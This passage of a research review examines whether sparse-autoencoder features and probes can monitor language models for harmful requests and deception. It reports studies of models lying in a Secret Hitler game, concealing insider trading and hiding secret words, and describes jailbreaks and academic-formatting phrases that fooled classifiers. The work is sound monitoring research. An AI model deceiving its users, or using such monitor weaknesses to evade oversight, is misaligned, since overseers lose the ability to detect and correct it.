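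Finally, Bhalla and colleagues group features with strong couplings, regardless of sign, using a standard algorithm for finding communities in a network. They then apply PCA to each group's activations and keep the groups in which a few dimensions account for most of the variation.

The signal from negative couplings disappears for rare features. If two features each fire on one token in a million, they should fire together by chance about 0.0001 times in 100 million tokens, so we would expect a count of zero whether or not they belong together. A developer would need about 100 trillion tokens to expect them to fire together 100 times by chance. Using text that is rich in the concept would help, though the developer would first have to collect it. If each feature fired on 5% of 10,000 harmful requests, we would expect both to fire on 25 of them by chance, so finding none would be informative.

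Features can also rarely fire together for reasons unrelated to a shared range of values. For example, features for poetry and computer code rarely fire on the same text. Top-K SAEs add to this effect because they keep only the K largest activations, so one feature can displace another. Strong negative couplings therefore identify only candidate families.

### Comparing five measures of similarity

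Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether two features belong together:

- the cosine between their decoder directions;
- conditional co-activation, the share of one feature's firings on which the other also fires;
- the Pearson correlation between their activation strengths;
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they coincide with how often they would by chance;
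- the Ising coupling.

The test used labels to select the top three features for each of three concepts, colours, weekdays and temperature. A good measure would give high scores to pairs of features from the same concept and low scores to all other pairs. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three groups most clearly. Decoder cosine and Pearson correlation did not separate them clearly.

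The researchers argue that family membership depends on which features fire together, not on the directions of their decoder vectors. This explains why decoder cosine fails, but not why Pearson correlation does, since it is also computed from activations. Pearson correlation may fail because two members can fire on the same inputs but respond in opposite ways, with one growing stronger and the other weaker as the temperature in the prompt rises. This can cancel out the positive correlation from firing together.

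The comparison used only nine features, with nine pairs that belong together. It also didn't test the hardest case, a family whose members never fire together. Conditional co-activation is zero for such features, so it could not have grouped seven mutually exclusive weekday features. Since it succeeded here, the selected members must have fired together fairly often. The synthetic benchmark gives little support for the hardest case either. There, the couplings formed the cleanest groups at a $K$ of about 8 to 16 and only weak groups at the lowest values, where features served several shapes.

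The full method then ran without labels on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, which has about 537 million possible pairs. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one that nobody had been looking for, related to uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. These examples show that the method can suggest families, but not what share of a concept's features each group contained, which someone building a monitor would need to know.

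Bhalla and colleagues themselves call recovery after training unreliable. Features that respond to several things blur the couplings, and dilution, which they found in Llama's SAEs, doesn't produce clearly separated groups. They regard the method as a workaround until researchers develop SAEs that learn whole manifolds.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, had less luck. They tried to recover manifolds from SAEs for vision models, using correlations and Ising-style couplings among other methods, "without great success". They also measured the effect of concepts that tend to occur together. Their artificial data contained 128 shapes, half of them straight lines, and they scored how much of each shape's variance a method recovered:

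| Method | Shapes occur independently | Some shapes tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE features grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE features grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks learned during training | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Partial correlation, like an Ising coupling, measures how two features are related after accounting for the others, and its performance fell much less than ValuePCA's when shapes occurred together. This supports the reasoning behind the Ising model, although the test didn't include that model. Safety concepts often occur together too. For example, text about malware contains a lot of ordinary programming, so a method that relies on raw correlation could put general coding features into a family for cyberattacks.

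### Reading a family through its decoder subspace

A family's features can also show where an activation lies on a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three features for weekdays and the top three for colours, and plotted three things for each set: the features' activations as coordinates, the partial reconstruction from those features, and the projection of the full activation onto the space spanned by their decoder directions. The projection came closest to the shape in the original activations.

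The weekday circle suggests why. If all seven decoder directions lie in one plane, Monday's and Tuesday's directions span that plane. Neither feature fires on a text about Thursday, so their activations and the partial reconstruction contain nothing about Thursday, but the projection still contains the whole weekday component. A monitor based on projection could therefore catch instances that belong to features missing from its family.

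However, real features for one concept won't all lie exactly in a small shared space, and unrelated features with overlapping directions would still cause false alarms. A second check on position within that space, such as whether the point lies near the circle, might reduce these false alarms. Bhalla and colleagues used projection to draw the shapes and didn't measure its coverage or false-alarm rate as a detector.

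### Learning the groups during training

Another option is to make the group the basic unit of the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the features into small blocks and applies the sparsity rule to whole blocks. In two of its three versions, the network keeps the $K$ blocks with the largest overall activation and lets every feature inside them take any value, positive or negative. It can then represent a whole circle with one two-feature block, and training does not reward splitting the circle into tiles.

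On artificial shapes, these blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance, while an ordinary Top-K SAE recovered about 53%. The monitor's score would be the length of a block's activation vector. In one version, the encoder reuses the decoder's perpendicular directions, so before the selection step this length equals the projection score times a constant.

Blocks don't guarantee complete coverage, however. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten such networks on the same artificial data, and some shapes split across two blocks or didn't emerge even from eight blocks. A rule that stops similar blocks from firing together raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, they found that most features were split among several blocks. Fel and colleagues also studied vision models, so neither study shows how well a block would detect a concept in text.

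Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, avoid co-activation counts. Each of their features multiplies two weighted sums of the activation, so a combination of features can describe a curved shape with a formula that depends only on the weights. They used the weights to find a subspace in which the first digits of a year form an off-centre circle. Because the search doesn't rely on these counts, rare concepts wouldn't pose the same statistical problem, provided the autoencoder learned them.

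### Whether deception has this kind of shape

Deception could plausibly vary by degree, from a slight exaggeration to an outright lie, but it also comes in distinct kinds, such as flattery and hiding a capability. If the differences are mainly of degree, an SAE might tile deception as it tiles temperature, and a developer could look for gaps between neighbouring values. Distinct kinds may have no such order, in which case finding some would not help much in finding the rest.

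In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using false answers to factual questions, deceptive roleplay, and statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. He scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive example ranks above a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes scored 0.61–0.80 when they used only the largest principal component of the activations and 0.91–0.99 when they used the top five. Kumar concluded that deception doesn't lie along a single direction.

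That comparison doesn't support the conclusion, because the largest principal component is the direction of greatest variation, which may not best separate lies from honest answers. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and Kumar's reached at least 0.998 on the factual questions. His tests across datasets are better evidence. In the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.46 on roleplay and 0.15 on contradicted beliefs, so its direction did not work for other kinds of deception.

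Kumar also found no group of directions that stood out from chance, and suggests that deception consists of many weak signals. But he made the chance baseline by randomly flipping the signs of the differences between honest and deceptive activations. If he flipped whole vectors, as the results suggest, the spread along each direction would hardly change, so the baseline would look almost the same as the real data and the test could miss even a clear manifold.

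*Rift* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, a largely shared linear signal. A probe trained on deception in Qwen also detected it in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and the signal carried over to other languages and a different way of eliciting lies. *Rift* compared models by describing each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. The results may differ because the two studies used different kinds of lies or compared activations differently. The lies in Kumar's study all came from instructions to deceive, and his probes scored equally well when the model ignored the instruction and answered correctly, so they may have detected the instruction rather than the deception.

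*Think Before You Lie* (2026), by contrast, found that deceptive answers changed more easily than honest ones when researchers reworded the question, resampled the answer or added noise to the activations. It attributes this to deception occupying narrower regions of the activation space. Covering narrow regions could take many small features, but instability alone doesn't show whether the regions join into a smooth curve or surface.

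*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on SAE features. Instructions to deceive shifted the features, mostly in the early and middle layers, and reversed the response of a few. The study labelled statements only as true or false and left degrees of truth to later work, so it couldn't have revealed a continuous scale.

A direct test would need deceptive answers graded by severity, with the topic and wording kept as similar as possible. Researchers could then check whether the activations follow the grades and whether moving along the resulting curve makes the model's answers more or less deceptive. The closest example in Llama so far is political bias, for which Bhalla and colleagues had GPT-5 write variations on an existing set of biased texts. A similar approach could provide the graded examples for deception.

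## Detecting harmful requests in Gemma 2 with one feature, twenty features and a dense probe

A family of features is worth building only if it detects its concept at least as well as a simpler method. For harmful requests, the most direct comparison is in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). The paper tests single SAE features, groups of up to 50 features and a dense probe on the same prompts, some of which were of a different kind from any in the training data.

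The team expected the SAE features to do better than the dense probe on the unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe can use anything that happens to separate the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, even punctuation. If SAE features represent concepts the model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to learn these coincidental differences.

### The prompts

The study used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a 9-billion-parameter chat model. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. After adding altered versions of the prompts, the team had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 held-out examples of the same kinds. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 examples from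 other sources, including harmless prompts that sound toxic.

Some of the altered prompts wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. Others kept harmful-sounding text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The out-of-distribution set used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that did not appear in training.

The innocent tasks are hard for a family that uses the any-member rule. A feature for weapons may fire on a passage about weapons even if the user only wants its words counted. A trained weighted sum can correct for this by giving a negative weight to a feature for word counting. But if a new prompt asks for the same passage in capital letters, the word-counting feature does not fire and the monitor raises a false alarm.

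The researchers reduced each feature to one value per prompt by taking its highest activation across all tokens (max pooling). This generally worked best, though using only the activation at the token that ends the user's message worked about as well.

### One feature, then twenty

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and held-out examples, and 0.999 out of distribution. It therefore ranked almost every harmful prompt, including those with new jailbreaks, above almost every harmless one.

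The best single feature did much worse than the dense probe and could not fit even the training set. Smith and colleagues then trained k-sparse probes with 2 to 50 features. Five features closed most of the gap to the dense probe, and about twenty were enough to fit the training set and classify the held-out examples almost perfectly. Out of distribution, the same probes did clearly worse than the dense probe. Choosing features by the difference in their average activations gave similar results to choosing them with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero.

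The twenty-feature family recovered most of what a single feature missed, but only on familiar kinds of prompt. Testing it on held-out examples from the same sources would not have revealed the drop in performance on unfamiliar kinds.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own conversations, which might have explained why they did worse than the dense probe. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data was no better, and neither was adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data. The researchers warn that their setup may be too noisy to reveal small differences, but a mismatch between the SAEs' training data and the probe's prompts doesn't seem to explain the rest of the gap.

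### The probe on the reconstruction

The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation $x$. This is not a practical detector, but it tests whether a better choice of features could close the gap. Inserting the decoder's formula into a linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $c$ gives

$$w \cdot \hat{x} + c = (w \cdot b + c) + \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, f_i(x)$$

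The probe on the reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of every feature in the dictionary, with weight $w \cdot d_i$ on feature $i$, so its family is in effect the whole dictionary. If it still does worse than a probe on $x$, the SAE has probably lost information that regrouping its features cannot restore.

It did do worse, mostly out of distribution:

| | Training | Held-out, same kinds | Out of distribution |
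|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probe on $x$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with the Gemma Scope reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If the losses are also in AUROC, the probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction scored about 0.951 out of distribution, and the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks below a random harmless one rose from about 0.1% to 4.9%. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of this loss, although it closed half the gap for the probes on selected features. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly concentrated the available information in fewer features and restored little of the missing information.

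The test isn't conclusive. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, far fewer than a large dictionary has features, so freely chosen weights on the features could express rules that weights of the form $w \cdot d_i$ cannot. The probe may also have learned a direction that transfers badly even though the reconstruction preserves a better one. One could check this by training the probe on labelled examples of the new prompts and seeing whether the loss in performance disappears.

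Other evidence suggests that the SAE's error contains useful information. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained detectors for prompts about biological weapons. Where features did worse than raw activations, they trained a second classifier on the error $x - \hat{x}$ and added its prediction as another input, which brought performance level with raw activations. The error alone did about as well as the features or the raw activations. The researchers suspect that the sparsity penalty shrinks each feature's activation and leaves a small remnant of it in the error. If so, part of the error repeats information already in the features.

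The encoder could also cause some of the loss. It computes each feature in a single step, whereas sparse coding searches, for each input, for the few activations that best rebuild it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares the two methods on toy data with three hidden variables. The training data combined variable 2 with 1 and with 3, but never 1 with 3. SAEs could not rebuild the missing combination, even with full supervision, while sparse coding recovered all three variables. A familiar harmful topic inside an unfamiliar jailbreak is also a new combination, so sparse coding with the same dictionary might recover some of the loss. However, linear probes also failed on new combinations in the toy experiments when there were more variables than dimensions, and the dense probe on Gemma did not fail.

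### A hundred and thirteen other tasks

Harmful intent might be poorly suited to SAEs. Smith and colleagues point out that its definition depends on who labels the data, and that it may not reduce to a few simpler concepts even in a perfect dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* covers a much wider range of concepts, with 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting basketball players' names to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of its results come from Gemma 2 9B.

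The study tests whether SAE probes help a developer who already has ordinary methods. For each task, it uses validation data to pick the best of five methods that work on raw activations, then records that method's test score. It then repeats the selection with SAE probes added to the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than in the first round.

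The researchers then tested harder conditions in which they thought readable features might help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels at random. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. The result for small training sets matters most for a safety monitor, because scarce labels are one of the main reasons to prefer features to a dense probe.

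For eight tasks, they also tested on a different kind of text than they trained on, and the dense probe again did better on average. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a feature for living rooms scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't fire on the French phrase. Anyone reading its English examples would have called it a living-room feature. A family for the concept would also need a feature for the French phrase, and only French examples would show that it was missing.

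Probes with 128 features did better than probes with 16, and SAEs with more active features per token did better than sparser ones. Dictionary size made little difference. The study also compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka, on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, so reducing absorption did not clearly improve detection.

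### Pooling over tokens

The main results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* come from probes that use only the last token of each text. Defenders of SAE probes can object that this ignores one of the probes' advantages, because SAE features, unlike raw activations, suit max pooling over tokens.

The maximum of a feature over a text records the strongest sign of one concept anywhere in the text. The entries of a raw activation have no clear meaning on their own. If two tokens have the activations $(2, -2)$ and $(-2, 2)$, taking the maximum of each entry (max pooling) gives $(2, 2)$, which is at right angles to both and describes neither token. Tillman and Mossing found that max pooling made probes on raw activations worse, although it accounted for the advantage of their SAE probes.

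Pooling did change the comparison across many tasks. On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time with max pooling, up from 2.2% without it. But a dense probe can also combine tokens if it learns which ones to attend to. An attention probe has two learned vectors, $q$ to weigh the tokens and $v$ to score them:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

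When *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* added attention probes to the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* also includes an attention probe, alongside SAE and linear probes with several pooling rules. A developer needs to compare SAE probes with an attention probe before crediting the SAE features with a gain.

Pooling made little difference in the DeepMind study, perhaps because Gemma's activations at the end of the user's message already combine the evidence of harmful intent. Tillman and Mossing found that max pooling made SAE probes worse at classifying sentiment in film reviews when labels were scarce. They think the last token holds most of the signal in this task and the others mainly add noise.

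Using more features is another possible remedy. Tillman and Mossing's probes did best with about 1,000 of the dictionary's 512,000 features, although ten were competitive for harassment when there was plenty of training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions experiments in which probes on the whole dictionary, with max pooling, beat dense probes on safety datasets, but those dense probes read only one token. A rule with a thousand weights is also hard to read. *GateWatch* (2026), which proposes monitors made of logical circuits, raises this objection to SAE classifiers with many non-zero weights. It adds that no weighted sum can express a rule such as "exactly one of these two features is active", and that a full SAE encoder takes up memory needed to serve users. Running the encoder for only a small family of features would avoid most of that memory use, but a family of a thousand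 would save less.

### Where features transferred better

Three results go against the general pattern, each for a particular reason. Bricken and colleagues trained their biological-weapons classifiers on synthetic prompts. The feature classifier could use the whole SAE dictionary, with a penalty that favoured few non-zero weights. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted to base64, it had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier trained on raw activations. On human-written prompts, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better. The team describes these results as preliminary. For these runs, it had also added extra biology text to the SAE's training data, and a developer might not have such text for every kind of harm.

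Tillman and Mossing found the opposite for language. Max-pooled SAE probes trained on English passages about harassment and violence transferred worse to other languages than last-token probes on raw activations. The gap between the methods was smaller when they moved from single messages to conversations. The living-room feature also failed when the language changed, so the translated prompts at Anthropic are weak evidence that features will work across languages.

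Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the clearest success, a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese company. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, trained the probes on synthetic messages in English and Japanese because it could not train on customers' real data. On real messages, the SAE probes found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and Goodfire calls this the first known enterprise use of SAEs as guardrails for a language model.

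Goodfire is evaluating its own system, though it also reports that a smaller language model it fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat them on partial matches. Detecting personal data also differs from detecting harmful intent, because a phone number is identifiable from a few tokens, whereas a harmful request may depend on the whole message. Goodfire suggests other reasons for its result, including the large difference between synthetic and real messages, the Japanese text, and a dictionary only eight times as wide as the activation, which may split features less. On English data alone, its SAE probes did not beat the probes on raw activations.

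A sparse probe can also outperform a dense one because the dense probe has too many inputs for its training data. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) trained detectors on 900 prompts to recognise when a model needs a tool. A probe with 151 inputs reached an AUROC of 0.934, while a dense probe with 94,720 inputs fit the training set almost perfectly but reached only 0.880. The 151 inputs came from individual neurons rather than SAE features, so sparsity helped without an SAE dictionary. The DeepMind team's dense probe had fewer weights than training examples, which made it less prone to this kind of overfitting.

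### How far to trust the dense probe

An AUROC of 0.999 is a poor guide to the false alarm rate at any particular threshold. If 0.1% of harmless prompts score above every harmful one, a probe with that AUROC must raise 1,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts to catch every harmful prompt. The AUROC is the same if 0.1% of harmful prompts instead score below every harmless one, but the probe can then catch the other 99.9% with no false alarms.

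Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found this with dense probes for harmful requests in four model families. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful. DeepMind's out-of-distribution set also contained harmless prompts that sound toxic, and its probe ranked them almost perfectly, so results depend on the prompts. A developer would have to measure false alarms on real traffic for both a dense probe and a family of features.

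When there is computing power to spare, Tillman and Mossing instead recommend adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and training a dense probe on the model's last-token activation. This prompted probe needed the fewest labels and mostly transferred well to new kinds of text, but it requires another run of the model. They also report, anecdotally, that a much smaller, fine-tuned moderation model matched or slightly beat all their probes.

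### Finding shortcuts in the training data

SAE features helped improve the dense probe in the DeepMind study by exposing a flaw in the dataset. In an early version, one of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones fired on question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could score well by detecting question marks. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues think they might never have noticed the problem without the features, unless they had read through the prompts. The dense probe would then presumably have learned the same shortcut and transferred less well.

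Bricken and colleagues used such a discovery to attack their classifiers. Their feature classifier treated requests for academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, because those requests were common in the harmless training prompts. They added each of three such requests to 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature classifier and the one trained on raw activations labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless, so the features had revealed a flaw that the raw-activation classifier shared. When they instead looked for a weakness using the raw-activation classifier's largest weights, they found polite phrases that rarely fooled either classifier.

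A probe on SAE features can still learn shortcuts, because a shortcut can have its own feature. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers for malicious prompts learned shortcuts from SAE features too. With features, though, a person can recognise the shortcut and remove it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tried this by having a language model rank eight features by the relevance of their labels. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, but a third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the new data, mainly because even relevant features did not fire on it.

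Other methods can find shortcuts too. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one feature fired mostly on punctuation and separated the two groups because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. Running an ordinary dense probe over a large body of text and reading its strongest examples revealed the same cue. In a post about their study, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write that features made finding shortcuts considerably easier in practice. They also believe the dense probe's strongest examples might miss a shortcut that is only the second or third most important, whereas a list of features would show it separately.

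A single-feature probe can be more accurate than the labels used to train it. CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, has many wrong labels. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels checked. On the mislabelled sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text was more accurate than a 128-feature probe, which was more accurate than the dense probe. A probe with one feature has little capacity to learn the labellers' mistakes. This may help only with systematic mistakes, since SAE probes had no advantage on average when the researchers flipped labels at random.

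### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng and colleagues explain the mixed record by whether the user knows the concept at the start. Detection starts with a known concept, such as harmful requests, and the user needs to find every instance. In discovery, the user is trying to find out which concepts matter. A researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline, and select the features that best predict clicks.

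Missed cases matter much less in discovery. A feature that fires on only some headlines about protests can still lead a researcher to suspect that such headlines get more clicks, and the researcher can then test the idea by labeling the headlines directly. A monitor has no such later check, so every miss counts against it. Peng and colleagues still don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, where they see growing positive evidence.

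Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects to the DeepMind test because he thinks even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that transfer better than dense ones. In his view, the result therefore doesn't show that the features are bad or incomplete, and a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team answered that safety researchers care about harmful intent as a concept, and that a large gap to the dense probe suggests SAEs aren't finding the right concepts, whatever the reason.

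Marks thinks features are most useful when labelled data can't isolate the problem, such as when a classifier that predicts people's jobs from their biographies relies on gender. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor a man, the labels can't separate gender from occupation, but a person can read the features and remove the ones that represent gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words worked well on the task he used to demonstrate this. The problem could be harder to avoid with deception, because a developer may be unable to collect examples that separate what a model believes from what it predicts people want to hear.

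For harmful requests, where labels exist, a family is more useful for explaining a dense probe than for replacing it. Splitting the activation into the reconstruction and the error gives

$$w \cdot x + c = (w \cdot b + c) + \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, f_i(x) + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The middle term divides part of the dense probe's score among the active features, and the last term, the error, is the part that no feature accounts for. Suppose a prompt scores 3.0 with a constant term of zero. If features for weapons and concealment together contribute 2.4 and the error contributes 0.6, a reviewer can see most of the reason for the alarm. If a feature for academic formatting contributes −2.5 to the score of a prompt that passed, such formatting may be a way to evade the monitor. If most of the score comes from the error, the dense probe may have detected something that the dictionary has no feature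 for.

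## Families chosen by label: deception features and a catalogue of safety features

A reviewer who uses features to explain an alarm has to trust the features' labels. Many developers rely on labels earlier, when they choose the family. They search a dictionary's labels for a word such as "deception" and keep the matching features, much as the imagined developer in Anthropic's safety-case sketch does for sabotage. The search is quick and requires no labelled texts.

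### Where labels come from

A language model usually writes the labels after reading the passages on which each feature fires most strongly. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, offers such automatic descriptions. Other researchers start from a concept and look for features that fire when it is present. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) points out that this approach depends on people's ideas about which concepts to look for and how to define them. A label search is limited both by its labels, which come from each feature's strongest examples, and by its search terms, which come from the developer.

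Those strongest examples are evidence about precision. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 passages and the top 20 all describe confidence tricks. "Deception" is a fair label for those 20, but the other 980 may be about something else. The label also provides no evidence about deceptive passages on which the feature never fired.

A label can also be much broader than its feature, so anyone who trusts the label will overestimate what the feature covers. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. New texts written to match the label didn't activate it at all, and it responded to one programming language, Dart. Another automatic label described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

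*SAGE* (2025) adds that labels written in a single pass often go untested and fail to capture features that respond to several distinct patterns. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, treats its own labels only as "brief interpretability anchors". Tian and colleagues found, across seven types of SAE, that the average feature became less likely to fire on texts resembling its own examples as the dictionary grew. A keyword search in a larger dictionary may therefore return more features, but each would, on average, miss more of these texts.

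A feature gets the label "deception" because its strongest examples mention or depict deceit, as crime reports and novels do. But a model that lies well produces text that reads like an honest answer, and there is no particular reason to expect a feature for the topic of deceit to fire on it.

### Lies in a party game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested labelled deception features on a lie that is easy to identify. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players secretly belong to opposing factions. The model enters a scripted game in round six as the Fascist Leader and wins if the others elect it president. Two players demand to know which party it belongs to, and the model lies if it claims to be a Liberal. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them.

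All 38 models lied at least once, though the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials, while the researchers report a 100% rate for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. They acknowledge that the game can't show that models lie spontaneously, because the prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win".

To see what happened inside a model, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". Most of the features they found didn't fire during most of the lies, including those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only feature 5665, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. They give no firing rates. An appendix describes three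 of the features, including those for betrayal and political falsehoods, as "consistently flagged", but it is unclear whether this refers to the keyword search or to the lies.

Under the any-member rule, a family of these five features would still have caught most of the lies, because the secrecy feature fired. The family might also have raised many false alarms. Every prompt in the game describes hidden roles and secret loyalties, so the secrecy feature could fire whether the model lies or confesses. The study reports no comparison with honest speeches, which would have shown whether this happens.

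The team also checked the features on published examples in which GPT-4, playing a stockbroker, hid insider trading from its managers. Gemma was only reading another model's lie, so a feature that tracks Gemma's own intention to deceive could reasonably not activate. These examples therefore test something different from the game.

In a second experiment, the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 hand-picked features from Goodfire's SAE, using a version of the game about snails and slugs. Turning deception features all the way down didn't stop the model from lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning them. However, suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but left the model barely coherent. Turning up a feature for people falling for trickery could also make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't.

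This is weaker evidence about monitoring than about control. A feature could fire on every lie without causing any of them, so it would work as a monitor even though steering with it failed. Conversely, Bal's inert features steered a model well but never fired.

### What separated the insider-trading responses

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without labels. They wrote 149 prompts based on the stockbroker scenario and sorted Llama 70B's responses into three groups: those where the model made the illegal trade, those where it found the trade but didn't make it, and refusals, which were the majority. They compared SAE activations for the trades and the refusals, using one SAE for Llama 8B and another for Llama 70B. When they plotted the activations with t-SNE, which places similar points close together on a flat map, the two groups formed separate clusters for both SAEs.

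The two groups of responses differ in whether the model made a trade, not in whether it lied, though the study describes them as deceptive and compliant. The labels of the features that differed most between the groups fit this reading: "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order contains a quantity and a transaction, while a refusal usually doesn't, so a search for the word "shares" might separate the groups too.

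The clusters aren't a detector either. The researchers didn't train a classifier or test on new prompts, so they report no coverage or false-alarm rate. They also chose the most distinctive features using the same 149 prompts that they plotted. They probably sorted the prompts by the 70B model's responses for both SAEs. If so, the activations of a smaller model that never made the decision could also separate the groups, which would point to differences in the text.

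*43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* used a contrast closer to deception, comparing responses in which a model hid something with responses in which it confessed. Anthropic had trained the model to deceive and released it for research. Forty-three features differed significantly between the two kinds of response, even after a strict correction for multiple testing. The difference also appeared in separately released data when features were pooled over the assistant's responses alone, but not when they were pooled over the full conversation. A well-chosen family can therefore seem to fail because of which tokens are monitored. A comparison with the original model showed that some of the features reflected language patterns that existed before the deceptive training.

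### Following secrecy through Qwen

Labels can also guide a search through a model's computation. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied Qwen3-4B with transcoders. These resemble SAEs but predict the output of a block inside a layer instead of rebuilding their input, which lets researchers trace how a feature in one layer influences features in later ones.

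Lim and colleagues used 100 prompts in which an instruction gave the model a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden, and the user then asked for it. They started from words such as "private" and "confidential" in the prompt, followed the links forward to the output, and noted features connected with negation, concealment or secrecy. They kept a feature if steering it changed whether the model revealed the word. This produced 112 "deception features". The ten most common each appeared in 55% to 95% of the prompts.

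Steering those ten features downwards made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Steering them upwards made it withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it. Two of them, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", accounted for much of the effect. Steering only these two downwards also made the model reveal the word in every case, while steering pairs of the other eight did so in 45.8% of cases on average.

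However, the same upward steering also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been withholding it, the opposite of what strengthening a deception feature should do. Strong steering may disrupt the model enough that it reveals the word by accident. The method added or subtracted five times a feature's activation, so an activation of 2 became 12 or −8, a much larger change than switching the feature off.

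The definition of deception is a bigger problem for monitoring. A model counted as deceptive whenever it didn't reveal the word, even though it had been told to protect the word. A customer-service model that refused to read out a password would meet this definition. The 55–95% figures are the study's closest measure of coverage, but they come from prompts that all contain words about secrecy, with no ordinary prompts for comparison. In *The Secret Agenda*, the only feature that fired reliably was also a secrecy feature.

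### Four kinds of lie in Gemma 2 27B

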